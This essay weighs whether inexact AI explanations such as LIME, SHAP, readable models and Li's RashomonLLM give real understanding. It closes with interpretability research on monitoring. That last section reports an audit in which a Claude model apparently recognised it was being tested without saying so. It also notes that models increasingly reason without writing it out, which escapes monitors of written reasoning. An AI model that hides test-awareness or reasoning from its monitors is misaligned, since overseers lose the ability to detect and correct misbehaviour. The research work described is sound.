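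If LIME is flagging, a grey patch makes no important difference to the output, but if it is focusing, the patch may make a difference that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network adds up evidence from twelve patches, each worth 1, and LIME's penalty limits the formula to ten patches. Ten patches get a score of 1. The other two matter just as much but get 0, so a viewer can't tell them from patches that have no effect.

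LIME can still be useful, because a developer can learn a causal pattern from a surrogate that works nothing like the network. When Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, LIME highlighted the snow in the background instead of the animal. A developer who sees this can predict that the classifier will fail on a husky in the snow, and can check the prediction with a few photographs.

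But the third premise is only that inexact explanations *probably* don't give much understanding, and a few successes can't refute that. Fleisher concedes that successful uses may currently be rare, because LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter and attackers can manipulate both. The notice for a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls disagreement between methods one of their biggest problems. Fleisher has therefore shown that inexactness alone doesn't rule out understanding, but experiments are needed to find out how often a particular method provides it.

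### Known limits and measured errors

The gas law has an advantage that most attributions lack, which is that physicists know where it fails and by how much. They can add corrections for the interactions between molecules:

PV/nRT = 1 + B · (n/V) + C · (n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin, warm gas, n/V is small and the corrections almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the uncorrected law overestimates the pressure by about 0.5% at one atmosphere and by roughly 10% at twenty. An engineer can look up the error and decide whether it matters for the job.

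Attributions vary in how much of this information they supply. A masking result needs no error estimate, because it is exact for the one altered input that produced it. A gradient's error shrinks faster than the size of the change, but the gradient doesn't show how large the change can be before it becomes inaccurate. LIME defines its neighbourhood by the weights it gives to the altered copies, and it can report how well its formula fits them. In the example with twelve patches, if LIME greys out each patch half the time and weights all copies equally, the formula accounts for 10/12, or 83%, of the variation in the output. A user could tell from that figure that something is missing, but not that the missing patches matter as much as the visible ones.

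An average also doesn't show which explanations are wrong. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites a comparison in which the best explanation method agreed with the original model almost 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. A rejected applicant who hears that figure still doesn't know whether the explanation is right in their own case.

SHAP scores add up exactly to the difference between the output and the baseline output, which can make them look free of error. But they also define a formula that predicts the output when some features are missing: start from the baseline output and add the scores of the features that remain. Here is what that formula predicts for three functions when one of their two inputs changes from 1 to 0:

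| Function | SHAP scores | Predicted output | Actual output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | ½, ½ | ½ | 1 |
| AND | ½, ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½, ½ | ½ | ½ |

The three functions have the same scores but different errors. For AND, the reading "removing x₁ lowers the output by ½" is false. Adding "give or take ½" makes it true, but so vague that the user would know to ask for more. An inexact attribution can therefore be sound if it includes its margin of error. For that, a user needs to know which output the scores explain, which changes to the input they cover, and how large the errors were when someone tested those changes. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards supply some of this information, but an ordinary heat map supplies none.

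### Telling idealization from deception

Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that a simplified model could in principle give some understanding of a network. But they argue that the builder of an ordinary scientific model chooses what to leave out, and so has some idea of how much it matters, whereas nobody knows how a deep network turns its input into its output. So nobody can say how a surrogate simplifies the network, or when the parts it leaves out might become important.

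This is a fair description of LIME, whose fitting procedure determines which patches to drop. But an engineer who suspects that a dropped patch matters can cover it and check whether the prediction changes. Omissions that nobody thinks to test are a harder problem.

Knoks and Raleigh also describe stronger objections. Durán compares surrogates to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which reproduced their apparent motions without explaining them. Fleisher responds to doubts of this kind by arguing that we should judge surrogates as we judge other scientific models, by their predictions, explanatory power and theoretical virtues. But successful prediction can't be enough, since Ptolemy's model had that too, and ProPublica's formula for COMPAS might match the scores while depending on the wrong feature. A better test is whether the surrogate predicts what happens when an engineer changes a feature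 in the network's input, a kind of experiment ancient astronomers couldn't run on the planets.

Sullivan accepts that idealizations can succeed and asks what makes some of them fail. In 2021 a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution in which, to save computation, nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The gas law is also false, but it isn't used to work out how much each molecule contributes to the pressure.

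Sullivan's framework covers an explanation's purpose, the values and measurable rules that govern its distortions, and how it reaches users. One rule comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose minimalist view allows a model to distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this condition at low pressure but not at high pressure. A surrogate that gives weight to race when the original model uses only age also fails, because it adds a cause that the original model doesn't use. Sullivan finds such failures common in the leading feature-importance methods and in counterfactual explanations, which are meant to show the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. Sullivan suggests remedies and doesn't recommend abandoning the methods.

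The two philosophers differ mostly in emphasis, because Fleisher sets a similar limit. Fleisher says that when a bank tells an applicant that a low income led to the rejection, this must be true of the decision. An idealized explanation may simplify how income and debt combine, but it must be right about whether income mattered.

### Models built to be readable

Rudin proposes building a model that people can read, so that nobody needs a surrogate. One example uses a few short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again, about as accurately as COMPAS. People can also learn things from a readable model that they can't learn from a list of scores. If a bank's rule is "approve anyone with savings or a guarantor", an applicant who has both can see that either would have been enough. SHAP would give both features positive scores without showing this.

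Rudin argues that readable models often do as well as black boxes on tables of meaningful columns. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, wasn't written to test that claim, but it compares both kinds of model on two large datasets. One task was to predict which customers would leave a bank, and the other which users of a Chinese video platform would click on a live stream. The last column shows how often a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one:

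| Task | Model | Accuracy | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | Sparse decision tree (readable) | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Bank | TabTransformer, a neural network | 82.5% | 89.8% |
| Bank | TabPFN-3, a neural network | 83.5% | 90.1% |
| Bank | Winner of a public competition | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Clicks | Logistic regression (readable) | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| Clicks | Gradient-boosted trees | 75.2% | 82.1% |
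| Clicks | DCNv2, a specialised neural network | 76.1% | 83.3% |

The readable models came close to the best black box but didn't always match it. The decision tree was more accurate than both neural networks but five points less accurate than the competition winner. Readable models do best when someone has already turned the raw data into informative columns. On the click data, logistic regression was 0.4 points less accurate than the boosted trees when the models received summaries of past behaviour, such as how often a user had clicked before, and 2.5 points less accurate when they received only fixed attributes, such as demographics and device type.

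Photographs don't have such columns. A rule about the brightness of one pixel is little help in recognizing dogs, because a dog can appear anywhere in the picture. Fleisher notes that many developers see deep networks as significantly more accurate for visual recognition and translation. In 2019, Chen and colleagues built an image network that compares parts of a bird with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network. People can read the final sum, but an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities. The problem is even harder for language, because nobody has written a readable program that performs like a large language model.

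### Many explanations in place of one

Li proposes to keep inexact explanations but use many of them. The argument begins with a theorem about what happens when the inputs change. Suppose that an explanation does about as well as the true model on the original data, with average losses that differ by at most ε₀, but that in some region its loss is higher by at least δ on average. Now replace a fraction λ of the data with cases from that region. On the new data, the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least

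λδ − ε₀

For example, suppose a surrogate matches a bank's model on 98% of applicants and is wrong about the other 2%, the self-employed. If the bank replaces a tenth of its applicants with self-employed ones, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 10% − 2% = 8%. The actual rate is 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%.

Li concludes that a small shift is enough to expose any simplified explanation, but a small shift exposes only a small error. For the surrogate to be wrong half the time, half the applicants would have to be self-employed. The theorem also does little to undermine an explanation whose limits are known. A bank that knows about the problem can tell users that the explanation doesn't cover the self-employed, just as physicists warn against using the gas law at high pressure.

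Li's other reason for wanting several explanations is that equally good models can have different ones. In a simulation, Li calculated credit scores from a linear formula with four features, trained five kinds of model to predict them, and compared the models' SHAP scores. The average size of the SHAP score for credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4, compared with 31.25 for the formula itself, and the order of the two least important features differed between models. One model's SHAP scores are therefore an uncertain guide to the formula behind the data. SHAP may still have described all five models correctly, since the models themselves may have differed.

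The proposed system, RashomonLLM, is named after the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that fit some data about equally well. It uses a language model to write rules that seem to explain a set of labelled examples, to make predictions with those rules, and to revise the instructions for writing rules based on the mistakes. Li runs this loop from 50 differently worded starting points, hiding a random fifth of the features in each round. A final step keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations.

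On the bank data, the system reached an accuracy of 92.1%, above the competition winner's 90.2%. It also beat the specialised networks on the click data, where Li varied the explanation:

| What the language model received | Accuracy on clicks |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation, single pass | 65.0% |
| Irrelevant text of the same length, repeated training | 71.1% |
| One explanation | 75.5% |
| Consensus of 10 explanations | 76.5% |
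| Consensus of 50 explanations | 77.1% |

The result with irrelevant text shows that the explanation's content matters, not just its length. Most of the improvement came from one good explanation. Combining 50 explanations added only 1.6 points, but that was enough to outperform DCNv2.

Li anticipates the objection that the consensus is itself an explanation, so the theorem applies to it too. Li replies that the region where the consensus fails should shrink as more explanations contribute, and that its usefulness is in any case a claim about the original distribution. This reply is plausible for errors that differ from one explanation to the next. But a majority vote can also remove true claims. Suppose either of two features is enough for a prediction, and half the explanations mention only the first while the other half mention only the second. Neither claim has more than half the votes,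 so the consensus omits both.

The results also don't explain why a particular bank's network rejected an applicant. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. By that standard RashomonLLM did very well on the simulated credit scores, where its ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true one, against 0.71 for SHAP. But a consensus about credit data needn't describe the network that a bank uses. Even within RashomonLLM, the experiments show that the text improves predictions overall, but they don't show that the language model followed the stated rules for each customer. Li also makes no claims about what causes the outcomes.

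### Explanations for use before completeness

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that safety work increasingly depends on catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

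One of the more promising approaches, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), turns a model's internal activity into text. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a list of internal numbers in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Unlike a heat map, each description comes with a measured error, which is the difference between the original and reconstructed numbers.

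That error doesn't measure whether the description is true as a person would read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so in principle the two copies could come to use a phrase with a meaning that a person wouldn't recognise. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

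Lindsey writes that concern about reasoning a model does not write down makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. A monitor that raises false alarms can still be worth running if investigators check each alarm by other means. A loan applicant, however, usually gets one explanation and has no way to check it.
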